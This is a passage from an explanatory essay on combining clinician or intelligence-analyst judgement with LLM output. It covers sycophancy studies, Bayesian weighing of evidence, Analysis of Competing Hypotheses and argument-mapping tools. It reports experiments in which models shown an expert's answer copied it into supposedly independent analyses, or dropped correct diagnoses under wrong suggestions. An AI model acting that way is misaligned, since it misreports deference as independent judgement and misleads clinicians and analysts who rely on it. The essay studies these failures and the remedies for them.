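Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 human-first cases after the clinician saw the model's analysis, and fell in 12. Seeing the analysis also allowed a clinician in the AI-first arm to point out that the model had wrongly listed a fever for a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C).

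The share of participants who were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91 to 99 per cent. At least 95 per cent in each arm said they would use the tool in their daily work, and about as many said its recommendations had made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. The participants had volunteered for a study of AI, so other clinicians may be less enthusiastic. Their added confidence is also justified only to the extent that the model's judgement was independent of their own, and in the human-first arm its independence was poor.

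### When the model has already seen the expert's answer

The model had instructions to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's input, but in the human-first arm that input arrived in the same message as the case. An LLM generates text from everything in its context, so the physician's input could still have affected the model's analysis.

The researcher who ran the sessions noticed that the model's answers resembled the clinicians', so the team checked 58 cases, 29 from each arm. The model's "independent" list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the model had seen those diagnoses, and in 3 per cent when it had not. The figures for next steps were 52 and 24 per cent. The check was small and unplanned, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

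Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, followed this up by testing 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model assessed each case under three conditions: with no list, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and with a misleading version of that list. The misleading version omitted the correct diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose. The instructions again asked for an independent analysis.

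After the models saw the expert's list, the proportion of their answers that shared at least three diagnoses with it rose from 65.8 to 93.5 per cent. The list also raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain must be copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the list. The misleading list lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, but by 29.8 for GPT-4o, 17.2 for Llama 3.3 70B and 10.4 for GPT-5 without reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro's share barely changed. The misleading list left out the correct diagnosis without arguing against it, and this was enough to make some models leave it out more often.

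Lopez and colleagues distinguish this copying from ordinary sycophancy, which a clinician can see when a chatbot changes its answer to agree during a conversation. The clinician cannot see that the entries in a list headed "independent analysis" were copied.

### How far a wrong suggestion moves different models

Other experiments put one wrong answer into the prompt and measure the effect on accuracy. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, used multiple-choice medical exam questions and added "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong option. In another version, the user also claimed to be a medical expert. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, gave models 200 open-ended cases in Turkish. They suggested a wrong diagnosis by writing either that the finding "is thought to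 be associated with" it or that a specialist radiologist had stated the finding was consistent with it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same questions without a suggestion.

| Experiment | Model | Plain suggestion | Expert's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christophe and colleagues | GPT-4o | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| | GPT-5.2 | −1.9 | −11.2 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | −4.2 | −19.8 |
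| | Kimi K2 | −2.4 | −10.9 |
| | Mistral Large 3 | −7.5 | −19.3 |
| | GPT-OSS-120b | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Geduk and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.3 | −14.0 | −29.0 |
| | Gemini 3 | −12.0 | −32.5 |
| | Grok 4 | −8.0 | −19.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −14.5 | −20.5 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | −6.5 | −15.5 |

Every model lost more accuracy when the suggestion came from an expert. The larger losses in the radiology experiment may reflect harder questions, since the models got only 53.5 to 65 per cent of them right without a suggestion. Gemini 3 was the most accurate model without a suggestion but lost the most accuracy when given the specialist's opinion, so a hospital cannot choose a model that resists suggestions by accuracy alone.

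Authority does not always have this effect. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* reports that five models gave in to pressure from simulated users in 7.1 per cent of responses, ranging from 2.4 to 15.3 per cent by model. The rate was highest, at 19.3 per cent, when the simulated user was a medical student. The study's cases all started from a unanimous correct treatment, which was probably easier to defend than a contested diagnosis.

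Newer models still change their answers when a user insists. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns without giving any new symptoms. When the diagnosis was a plausible alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7 per cent of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7 per cent, against an average of 32.1 per cent for all nine models tested. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of these conversations, mostly to something the patient had not named. Checking a model's answer only for the expert's own words can therefore miss much of the expert's influence. The users here were patients, and none of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026.

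A model can reasonably give weight to a specialist's opinion, as a careful human colleague would, because specialists are usually right. These experiments use only wrong suggestions, so they show how far an opinion can move a model but exaggerate the harm in ordinary use. If a clinician wanted only the model's best answer, including the specialist's opinion might well be sensible. It becomes a problem when the merged account presents that answer as a separate judgement.

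### What the model's agreement is worth

Agreement between two assessors supports a conclusion to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the conclusion were wrong. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of the model's agreement is

$$LR_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{P(\text{model agrees} \mid \text{expert right})}{P(\text{model agrees} \mid \text{expert wrong})}$$

Lopez and colleagues measured something close to these two probabilities. They had each model give a diagnosis, then presented a clinician's argument against it. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when the model was right. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's view 100 per cent of the time when the clinician was right and 97 per cent of the time when the clinician was wrong. The ratio is 1.03, so a clinician who was 50 per cent sure beforehand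 should be 51 per cent sure after persuading GPT-4o.

GPT-5 with reasoning switched its answer about 27 per cent of the time when the clinician was right and 6 or 7 per cent when the clinician was wrong. The ratio is about 4, so a switch could raise the same clinician's confidence in their own answer from 50 to 80 per cent. But the model also rejected nearly three in four correct arguments. Models that accepted more correct arguments generally accepted more bad ones as well.

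Few clinicians know these rates for the model they use, and the model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. In the experiment by Geduk and colleagues, average confidence was a few points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when the prompt contained no suggestion. That difference disappeared when the prompt included a specialist's wrong opinion. Accuracy fell to 35.5 per cent in that condition, while average confidence was still 76.7.

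### Keeping the two judgements apart

The most direct remedy is a blind first pass, in which the model receives the case without the expert's opinion. All these experiments include such a run as a baseline, which shows how accurate the model is when an expert's mistake can't mislead it. The model was also blind in the AI-first arm of the Everett trial, but clinicians read its output before answering and may have anchored on it. Everett and colleagues cite an earlier radiology study that found this kind of anchoring. Both sides could stay blind if the expert wrote down an answer that the model never received. Geduk and colleagues suggest recording both judgements first but say they did not test this, and Lopez and colleagues recommend running the model first but did not try it on clinicians.

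Blinding the model takes care. A referral letter that says "probable pneumonia" includes an opinion that the model will read, even if the current clinician has written nothing. Lopez and colleagues cut off each published case before the doctors began to discuss it, and a hospital would need to do something similar with its own notes.

The merging step can reintroduce the problem if the model that made the blind assessment also writes the merged account, because the expert's view then reaches it as a challenge from its user. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models endorsed a conflicting answer more often when it came as a user's follow-up than when they had to evaluate both answers side by side. This supports giving the merge to a separate instance of a model, one that made neither assessment. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not involve an expert and a model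 building a diagnosis together.

*Diagnostic Teammate*, an online demonstration based on the Everett trial, calls the model once for the blind assessment and again for the synthesis, and labels who suggested what. It shows that the arrangement is easy to build, but offers no results. The experiments with expert opinions suggest hiding which assessment is the expert's from the model that merges them, and having an ordinary program restore the names afterwards. Small details of presentation also matter, since Christophe and colleagues found that a claim of expertise did far less damage in the system prompt than in the user's message.

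No experiment has measured the benefit of keeping the original answers, but the Everett trial gives a good reason to keep them. The team discovered the copying only because they had full transcripts and could compare the model's lists with the clinicians'. In the merged text alone, the two assessors would have appeared to agree.

Other measures reduce the influence of an opinion that the model has already seen. Lopez and colleagues prefaced the clinician's notes with a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. The misleading list had made GPT-5 include the correct diagnosis 10.4 points less often, and the statement reversed that drop while preserving the benefit of good notes. It did little to return the correct diagnosis to the top of GPT-5's list.

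They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Without this filter, the models repeated an average of 32.1 per cent of the misleading steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal. The filter reduced this to 5.3 per cent, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps. Longer reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Christophe and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of another model, Qwen 3, were especially vulnerable to a claimed expert.

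### The convoy, blind and contaminated

Suppose the analyst watching the convoy thinks an attack is 60 per cent likely. The analyst's note cites the human source's record of planted stories and the risk that the autumn routine is a cover. In the blind run, the model receives the images and the archive but not this note. It ranks an exercise first because the column resembles those of earlier autumns, and an attack last because it finds no field hospital in the images.

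The merged account records agreement on the column's size, position and likeness to earlier columns, but disagreement on what that likeness proves, since a staged exercise would look the same. To resolve this, the analyst can ask for new images and look for field hospitals and fuel trucks that an exercise would not need.

In the contaminated run, the analyst pastes the note in with the images. The model now ranks an attack first and describes the halt as forward staging. The autumn pattern, the one piece of evidence the model was best placed to contribute, is reduced to a subordinate clause. The merged account reports that analyst and model independently assess an attack as most likely, although the model's assessment repeats the analyst's opinion.

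Some invented rates show how much this matters. Suppose the blind model ranks an attack first in 60 per cent of cases where one is coming and 15 per cent where none is, and its errors are independent of the analyst's. Its failure to rank an attack first here has a likelihood ratio of 40/85, which lowers the analyst's probability of an attack from 60 per cent to 41. Suppose also that when the analyst expects an attack, the contaminated model agrees in 95 per cent of cases where one is coming and 90 per cent where none is. Its agreement then raises the probability from 60 per cent to only 61. A minister who mistook this for the blind model's agreement, which has a likelihood ratio of 60/15, would raise it to 86.

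No comparable trial with intelligence analysts appears to exist. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that writing with AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretation, although their professional standards value dissent. This is plausible, but the article does not measure the effect. The medical scores cannot substitute for a measurement in intelligence work, because they come from short written cases that contained all the relevant facts and no planted evidence. The contamination should carry over to intelligence work better than the scores do, because it arises from how models respond to an opinion in their input, but its size there is unknown.

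Secrecy complicates the workflow because the analyst's reasons may be too sensitive to share with the system that merges the accounts. A blind first pass is easier because the model doesn't need those reasons. An intelligence service could also measure contamination by running the model on old cases with and without the analyst's note and counting how often the conclusions changed. It could do this without waiting to learn what each convoy was for.

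## Weighing the evidence for and against each hypothesis

In a merged account, the expert and the model each rank the hypotheses. Alternatively, the expert can name the hypotheses, the model can list the evidence for and against each one without giving a ranking, and the expert can then judge between them. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed this design in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it evaluative AI. He contrasts it with recommendation-driven support, in which the system gives an answer and then justifies it.

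With the breathless patient, the clinician might ask about heart failure first. The system lists the swollen ankles as evidence for it and the fever as evidence against it, then lists the evidence for and against pneumonia. The clinician adds the missed tablets to the evidence and decides on a diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, which shows the evidence in an image for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

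The hope is that people will compare the hypotheses themselves if the system doesn't give them an answer to accept or reject. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, suggests that this approach fits abductive reasoning better than a recommendation does and may reduce over-reliance on the system.

### How much each item is worth

A list of points for and against needs some measure of strength, or five weak points will seem to outweigh one strong one. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

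$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight means that item $x$ supports hypothesis $h$, a negative weight means that $x$ counts against $h$, and a weight of zero means that $x$ makes no difference. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the weights of conditionally independent items can be added. With logarithms to base 2, a weight of +1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them.

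The table below applies this to the convoy. The first three columns of numbers give invented probabilities of seeing each item of evidence under each hypothesis. The last column gives the item's weight in favor of an attack over an exercise.

| Evidence | Exercise | Coercion | Attack | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The column includes tanks and artillery | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| It resembles the columns of earlier autumns | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1 |
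| The images show no field hospital | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Fuel trucks are arriving | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +3 |

An army brings tanks and artillery to an exercise or a show of force as well as to an attack, so their presence doesn't help distinguish between these hypotheses. An analyst might still mention them first because they fit the story of an attack so well. The other three items add up to +1, which doubles the odds of an attack relative to an exercise.

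The most probable hypothesis depends on the starting probabilities as well as the total. If the starting probabilities were 60 per cent for an exercise and 20 per cent each for coercion and an attack, the four items would raise the probability of an attack to 36 per cent, but an exercise would still be the most probable at 55 per cent.

An item's weight also depends on the rival hypothesis. The resemblance to earlier columns has a probability of 0.4 under an attack, 0.8 under an exercise and 0.2 under coercion, since a threat works better when it looks unusual. The resemblance therefore counts against an attack if the alternative is an exercise, but in favour of an attack if the alternative is coercion. The formula combines all the rivals into "not $h$", weighting each by its probability. A list headed "evidence against an attack" can therefore mislead unless it names the alternative.

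Le and colleagues let the expert adjust the total by multiplying each weight by an importance factor, $\gamma$. In their example, a clinician sets $\gamma$ to zero to ignore dense hair in a skin image, even though the model gives it a high weight. Similarly, an analyst who believes the adversary is copying its autumn routine on purpose could set $\gamma$ to zero for the resemblance to that routine. The total would rise to +2, and the record would include both the model's figure and the analyst's reason for discarding it.

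Le and colleagues' model learned its probabilities from past cases with known answers. Intelligence services have few such cases, so an analyst or an LLM would have to estimate most of the numbers in the convoy table.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have used a table like this for decades. In Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the hypotheses head the columns, the items of evidence form the rows, and the analyst rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer describes the method as a "surprisingly effective, proven process" that leaves an audit trail.

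The method has eight steps. The analyst lists the hypotheses, lists the evidence, fills in the matrix, removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses, and adds up the inconsistencies. The analyst then checks whether the conclusion depends on a few critical pieces of evidence, reports on all the hypotheses, and names future events that would confirm or undermine the conclusion.

Only inconsistent ratings count towards the score, and the hypothesis with the fewest points against it ranks first. Heuer wanted to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a hypothesis one already favours. Such evidence often fits rival hypotheses too, as the tanks do. The emphasis on disproof also resembles a view of science in which evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. That view suits universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan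 refutes. The convoy is a less suitable case because the missing field hospital makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Suppose an "inconsistent" rating counts as one point against a hypothesis and a "very inconsistent" rating counts as two. The analyst rates the resemblance to earlier columns as inconsistent with coercion and with an attack, the missing field hospital as inconsistent with an attack, and the fuel trucks as inconsistent with an exercise and with coercion. An exercise ranks first because it has one point against it and the other hypotheses have two each. If the analyst instead rates the fuel trucks as "very inconsistent" with an exercise, all three hypotheses tie. The ratings are too coarse to show that the fuel trucks are much stronger evidence than either of the other items, and the scores leave out the starting probabilities.

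### Tests on analysts and lay people

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half of the analysts were trained in ACH for half a day and had to use it, while the others worked as they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 attributes, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the right answer was a tribe with a probability of 46 per cent.

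| Share of analysts who | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| identified all 12 items of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 80% | 32% |
| used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| ranked two or more tribes as equal | 80% | 19% |
| reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |

ACH made analysts more thorough, but it barely changed how often they chose the right tribe. Random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The groups were small, and some of the figures for the second group cover only 16 analysts, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) summarises an earlier analysis of the same experiment, which found that the ACH group assigned less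 coherent probabilities.

Karvetski and Mandel then tried the method with vaguer evidence, closer to what analysts get. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence was a background check, described in words such as "likely", and claims from two informants with ratings for reliability. These cases had no known answers, so they measured coherence instead of accuracy. ACH did not improve coherence, and its users were slightly less consistent when the same problem was repeated with the two hypotheses swapped.

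The participants had also estimated beforehand how likely each kind of evidence was to be true. In the ACH matrix, evidence that should have had no effect by their own estimates still had about 32 per cent of the effect of conclusive evidence. ACH is supposed to prevent this error, which amounts to counting the tanks as evidence of an attack.

### The case for keeping the method

A more favorable result came in January 2000, when Robert Folker of the US Air Force compared the structured approach with less formal ones and found that it had a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006).

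They can also object that the tribe problem was too tidy, since it supplied every hypothesis and number. Dhami and colleagues reply that the method should have worked better on an easy problem than on a messy one. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a matrix may be most useful when an analyst has hundreds of reports to keep track of, and the ACH group did overlook less of the evidence.

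Another possible defence of ACH is that the analysts didn't follow it. Only five of the 25 ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as ACH requires, and most of the others also counted evidence in favour. The experiment therefore tested ACH as trained analysts use it. But following the rule strictly might not have helped, because it would have made them discard relevant information.

About a third of the ACH group reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrices, and a reader who relied on one of those matrices to understand the conclusion would be misled. This weakens the case for ACH as a record of the reasoning, though it may still be worthwhile for that purpose even if it doesn't improve the answer.

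The newest defence of testing competing hypotheses is that AI removes the labour. A national security professional writing in The Cipher Brief argues that AI makes it both more important and more achievable, because tools can now do it at scale. In *GroundWork*, a system by Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), an LLM maps the structure of the arguments and marks whether each item of evidence supports or attacks a claim, and the user can override its marks. The evaluation included a study with four experts, none of them an intelligence analyst, so it offers little evidence on accuracy.

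Only one of the 25 ACH analysts applied the scoring rule consistently. A program could easily do so, but it wouldn't fix a badly designed rule. It would be better to have an LLM estimate how probable each item of evidence is under each hypothesis, and have a program combine those estimates with the hypotheses' starting probabilities. According to Dhami and colleagues, British defence intelligence already asks its analysts for scores based on such probabilities, but then has them add up the scores. Bayes' rule requires multiplying the probabilities instead.

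### When the right hypothesis is missing

Neither evaluative AI nor ACH helps if nobody thinks of the right hypothesis. A clinician who forgets that a long flight can cause a lung clot won't ask the system for evidence about a clot. An LLM could propose hypotheses as well as weigh them, and *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well LLMs do this.

The HypoArena benchmark has 988 cases from six fields, including biomedical research, company finances and accident investigation. An LLM turned expert documents into case files that left out the conclusions. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses from these files, with reasons or ways to test them, and another LLM compared the results in pairs. The resulting ranking of the models closely matched human experts' ranking.

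In one version, the models answered directly. In the other, they could choose from 12 structured techniques adapted from intelligence analysis, including ACH. The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost 60. About 365 points separated the best model from the worst. A model's rating without the techniques barely predicted whether they would help it. One way the techniques did harm was by narrowing the set of hypotheses, which Zhong and colleagues call candidate compression.

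This result suggests that a method designed for people may not reliably make a model reason more rigorously. But the models chose their own combinations of techniques, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ACH. The judges also compared the quality of the hypotheses, which doesn't establish whether they were true.

The hypotheses drawn from the original documents were ranked anonymously against the models' hypotheses and came fourth overall, behind those from three models. They came second in accident investigation, the field most like diagnosis and intelligence analysis. Stronger models have appeared since. In the convoy case, it would make sense to have a model propose hypotheses directly and add them to the analyst's list before either starts weighing evidence.

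### Evidence lists compared with recommendations

Le and colleagues compared evaluative AI with the usual kind of recommendation in an experiment with 302 lay people. The participants estimated whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age and location. One group saw the model's answer and the weights of evidence for it. Another saw the same weights without being told which answer they referred to. A third saw the weights for all three price levels but no answer. The researchers chose the houses so that the model gave the wrong price level for half of them.

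| Measure | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. People who saw the evidence for all three prices scored only slightly better than the other groups. Someone who gave every answer a confidence of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, better than any of the groups.

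This gain came from being able to compare the evidence for all three prices. Withholding the answer was not enough, since the group that saw evidence for a hidden answer did no better than the group that saw the answer. The comparison might have helped just as much alongside a recommendation, but no group in this experiment saw both.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) did include such a group. In the study, 290 British participants judged whether a theme was present in a text. Some had no AI, some explored the evidence without a recommendation, and the others had a recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with a way to explore alternative interpretations. The study measured how well participants could tell whether the theme was present separately from how readily they said it was. Accuracy alone can hide a difference in how readily people say yes. For example, two systems might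 make clinicians equally accurate overall, while one leads them to miss more illnesses and the other leads them to treat more healthy people.

People can also work out the model's answer from the evidence. If all the hypotheses start out equally probable, the model's answer is the one with the highest total weight. In a follow-up experiment by Le and colleagues, 95 other participants explained their choices. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. The price was in fact high, but every participant chose medium, even though the model's recommendation was hidden.

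### What withholding the answer costs

A model that is wrong half the time makes recommendations look worse than they would in a good hospital. The results of Le and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how accurate a model can be before withholding its answer does more harm than good. When the model was right, the group with evidence for all three prices agreed with it 6.6 percentage points less often than the group that saw its answer. When it was wrong, they avoided its mistake 20.6 points more often. Suppose, generously, that everyone who avoided the mistake then chose the right price. If $q$ is the share of cases in which the model is right, the evidence lists improve accuracy only if

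$$20.6\,(1-q) > 6.6\,q$$

This holds when the model is right in fewer than about 76 per cent of cases. The true threshold is probably lower, because some people who reject a wrong answer will choose another wrong one. The estimate also assumes that people would rely on a more accurate model just as much.

Diagnostic models can exceed that threshold, and when they do, withholding their answers may well lower accuracy. Miller accepts that recommendations may be the best approach for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale. The case for withholding is stronger when nobody knows how accurate the model is, as is usual in intelligence work, or when the expert has important information that the model lacks. The experiment hardly tested the latter condition, because its participants knew little about the houses that the model did not.

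The effect on decision time is less clear. In the experiment, people took no longer with evidence lists than with recommendations, but they had only 18 weights to look at, one for each pairing of six features with three prices. A clinician with thirty findings and eight possible diagnoses would have 240. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI demands more mental effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations. A doctor with minutes to treat a stroke cannot work through a long matrix, but an analyst who has been watching a convoy for a week probably has time to.

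A list can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose ten independent items bear on a hypothesis, five with a weight of +1 and five with a weight of −1, so they cancel out. If the model leaves out three of the negative items, the total becomes +3 and the odds appear eight times higher, although every item on the list is true. Sycophancy could easily cause such omissions when an expert asks only about a favoured hypothesis, since the model can infer the expert's view from the question.

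*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a safeguard from software engineering for LLMs that look for the causes of faults in heavy vehicles. Each LLM must enter at least one piece of evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none. This stops a model from ignoring contrary evidence altogether, but a single weak objection would satisfy the rule. A stricter procedure would have the model weigh everything in the case file against every hypothesis before choosing what to display, and keep the full matrix for the expert to inspect. Even that cannot protect an analyst from evidence planted by an adversary. ACH may be particularly easy to exploit, because a few planted items that seem inconsistent with an attack could push that hypothesis to the bottom of the ranking even when it is true.

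## Shared argument maps and records of sources

A matrix gives each item of evidence its own row, which hides how the items depend on one another. The convoy table would not show that two rows come from the same informant, or that another row matters only if the analyst believes a particular witness. An argument map shows these connections in a diagram where each box holds one claim and each arrow means that one claim supports or attacks another. Because the claims are separate, an expert can strike out a single premise or a program can add an objection to it, and everyone can see which conclusions change.

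Toniolo and colleagues designed the tool CISpaces with professional analysts. They began with a three-hour focus group of five experienced analysts, who wanted above all to save time and cared a great deal about where information came from. The AI in CISpaces, which is an older kind than an LLM, applies explicit rules of argument to a map that the analyst draws.

### How analyst and software build a map

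The analyst drags incoming reports onto a workspace, adds claims and draws links between them. A supporting link can have a label that names its argumentation scheme, a template for a common but fallible kind of reasoning. In an argument from expert opinion, for example, a claim is plausibly true because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. Other schemes are used to reason from a cause to its effect, or to connect a person to an act, perhaps because the person was at the scene.

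Each scheme comes with critical questions about its usual weak points. For a causal argument, these include whether the cause occurred, whether it came before the effect and whether something else could have produced the effect. When the analyst selects a question, CISpaces adds the unfavourable answer to the map as an attack. For example, if the analyst selects "How credible is this source?", CISpaces adds a box stating that the source is not credible, and the conclusion loses its support until the analyst finds a reason to reject the objection.

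These objections are the software's main contribution to the content of the explanation, but the contribution is modest. They come from a fixed list, so an analyst studying a convoy gets much the same objections as one studying a poisoned well. They make the explanation joint only when an analyst answers one and the answer becomes part of the reasons.

CISpaces can also add evidence from the public. In a fictional case that two American analysts helped to write, people fall ill in the city of Kish, and the analyst asks residents about their tap water. Ten replies give an average temperature of 21.1°C, which counts as evidence of contamination because it is not below 20°C. The most common answer about colour is "clear", which counts against contamination. The software puts both arguments on the map and leaves the question open. An average of 19.9°C would have counted against contamination,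 so a small difference in the data can reverse an argument.

### Which claims can stand together

Once the map has attacks on it, someone has to work out what survives. CISpaces does this with a theory of argumentation that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The theory ignores what the arguments are about and considers only which ones attack which. A set of arguments $S$ is admissible if

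- no argument in $S$ attacks another argument in $S$, and
- whenever an outside argument attacks a member of $S$, some member of $S$ attacks that argument in return.

A preferred set is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. CISpaces presents each preferred set to the analyst as one coherent hypothesis, with supported claims in green and defeated ones in red.

Suppose a new report arrives about the convoy. A clerk at the adversary's headquarters says that the column has orders to cross the border. A simplified map might contain four arguments:

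- $R$: the clerk reports orders to cross, so an attack is coming.
- $E$: the column resembles those of earlier autumns, so this is an exercise.
- $D$: the clerk moved to another department in spring and no longer sees orders.
- $C$: a second source saw the clerk handling orders last week.

$R$ and $E$ attack each other because their conclusions conflict. $D$ attacks $R$, and $C$ attacks $D$.

| Arguments on the map | Preferred sets | Surviving hypotheses |
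|---|---|---|
| $R$, $E$ | {$R$} and {$E$} | Attack or exercise |
| $R$, $E$, $D$ | {$D$, $E$} | Exercise |
| $R$, $E$, $D$, $C$ | {$C$, $R$} and {$C$, $E$} | Attack or exercise |

At first, either hypothesis can stand. The doubt about the clerk then defeats the report, because nothing on the map counters it, and only the exercise hypothesis remains. Confirmation that the clerk still sees orders defeats the doubt and restores the report. This does not make an attack more probable than an exercise, because the method does not represent probability. Coercion never appears because nobody has put an argument for it on the map, although the critical question about other causes might have prompted the analyst to add one.

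The method also doesn't account for the strength of an objection. CISpaces accepts an unsupported claim until something attacks it, and it leaves out the rankings of arguments that some versions of the theory use. An anonymous rumour that the clerk lies would therefore defeat the report as completely as a signed confession. Toniolo and colleagues kept the set of concepts small so that analysts would need less training, which is reasonable for a prototype. But an adversary could discredit a truthful source by planting a single doubt that the analyst could not answer.

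### Recording where each claim came from

CISpaces attaches a provenance record to every box. The records follow PROV, a web standard with three basic elements: entities, such as a report or an image; activities, such as translating or summarising; and agents, the people or programs responsible for an activity. An analyst can follow the links back to the primary sources. Since a program can be an agent, the record could also show that an LLM had summarised a report before the analyst read it.

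The software searches these records for a few patterns, such as who created a document and from what, and the analyst can add a result to the map as an argument for or against believing the claim. In the Kish case, one explanation of the illness depends on a claim that emergency crews are using local water. The record traces this claim to a crisis report based on water samples and field observations, but the dates show that the report is a year old. Rejecting the claim reduces the number of hypotheses from three to two. One of the remaining two no longer explains why people are ill, so the analyst can see what still needs investigating.

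A hospital could use the same kind of record. The daughter's remark that the breathless patient had stopped taking her heart tablets may appear in the triage form, the admission letter and an LLM's summary of both. A clinician who reads all three might count the remark three times, and would be wrong to treat it as confirmed by a pharmacy.

### What six analysts thought of CISpaces

Toniolo and colleagues evaluated CISpaces with six expert analysts from Britain and the United States, none of whom had been in the focus group. Most had encountered argument-mapping tools before but seldom used them in their current jobs. The analysts watched a ten-minute video of someone building and evaluating an analysis, then answered 35 multiple-choice questions on a five-point scale and 17 open-ended questions.

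Most median answers were more favourable than neutral. The analysts tended to agree that CISpaces could make analyses more robust and help them decide between hypotheses, and that they would use it if they had it. One valued seeing where each hypothesis had support. Another described how a single piece of information, reported in several ways, can look like several pieces. A provenance record should reveal this double counting.

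The analysts' main complaint was time. One expected that writing out the boxes and drawing the links would take ten times as long, and "time is the one thing that analysts don't have". Others saw more use for mapping in long-term strategic work or in training new analysts. They also wanted proper instruction and compatibility with their existing systems, and worried about security limits on sharing a map.

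The questionnaire measured perceived usefulness and the intention to adopt the tool, which is reasonable for an early prototype. It could not measure accuracy, because none of the six analysts built a map or worked on a case with a known answer. It is also unclear whether analysts would answer forty critical questions seriously, or whether their conclusions would match their maps. Analysts using ACH often reached conclusions that did not match their matrices.

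In a statistical analysis of the answers, analysts who expected better output from CISpaces rated it slightly less useful. Toniolo and colleagues attribute such odd results to the sample of six people, which is too small to support a firmer conclusion.

### Causal networks

A Bayesian network is also a diagram that several people can edit, but it can represent degrees of doubt. Each node is a variable, such as the column's purpose, and each arrow means that one variable directly influences another. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When the user enters an observation, the software recalculates the probabilities of all the other variables.

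Take a small network for the clerk's report, with one node for the column's purpose, one for whether the clerk is reliable and one for the report itself. For simplicity, let the purpose be either an attack or an exercise, with equal probability. Suppose a reliable clerk would report an attack 90 per cent of the time if one were coming and 10 per cent of the time if not, while an unreliable clerk would report one half the time in either case. If $r$ is the probability that the clerk is reliable, the report's likelihood ratio is

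$$\frac{0.9\,r + 0.5\,(1-r)}{0.1\,r + 0.5\,(1-r)}$$

When $r$ is 50 per cent, the report raises the probability of an attack to 70 per cent. If a doubt lowers $r$ to 20 per cent, the probability falls to 58 per cent, and if confirmation raises $r$ to 90 per cent, it rises to 86 per cent. The doubt reduces the report's effect but doesn't eliminate it, and a weak confirmation would restore only part of what was lost.

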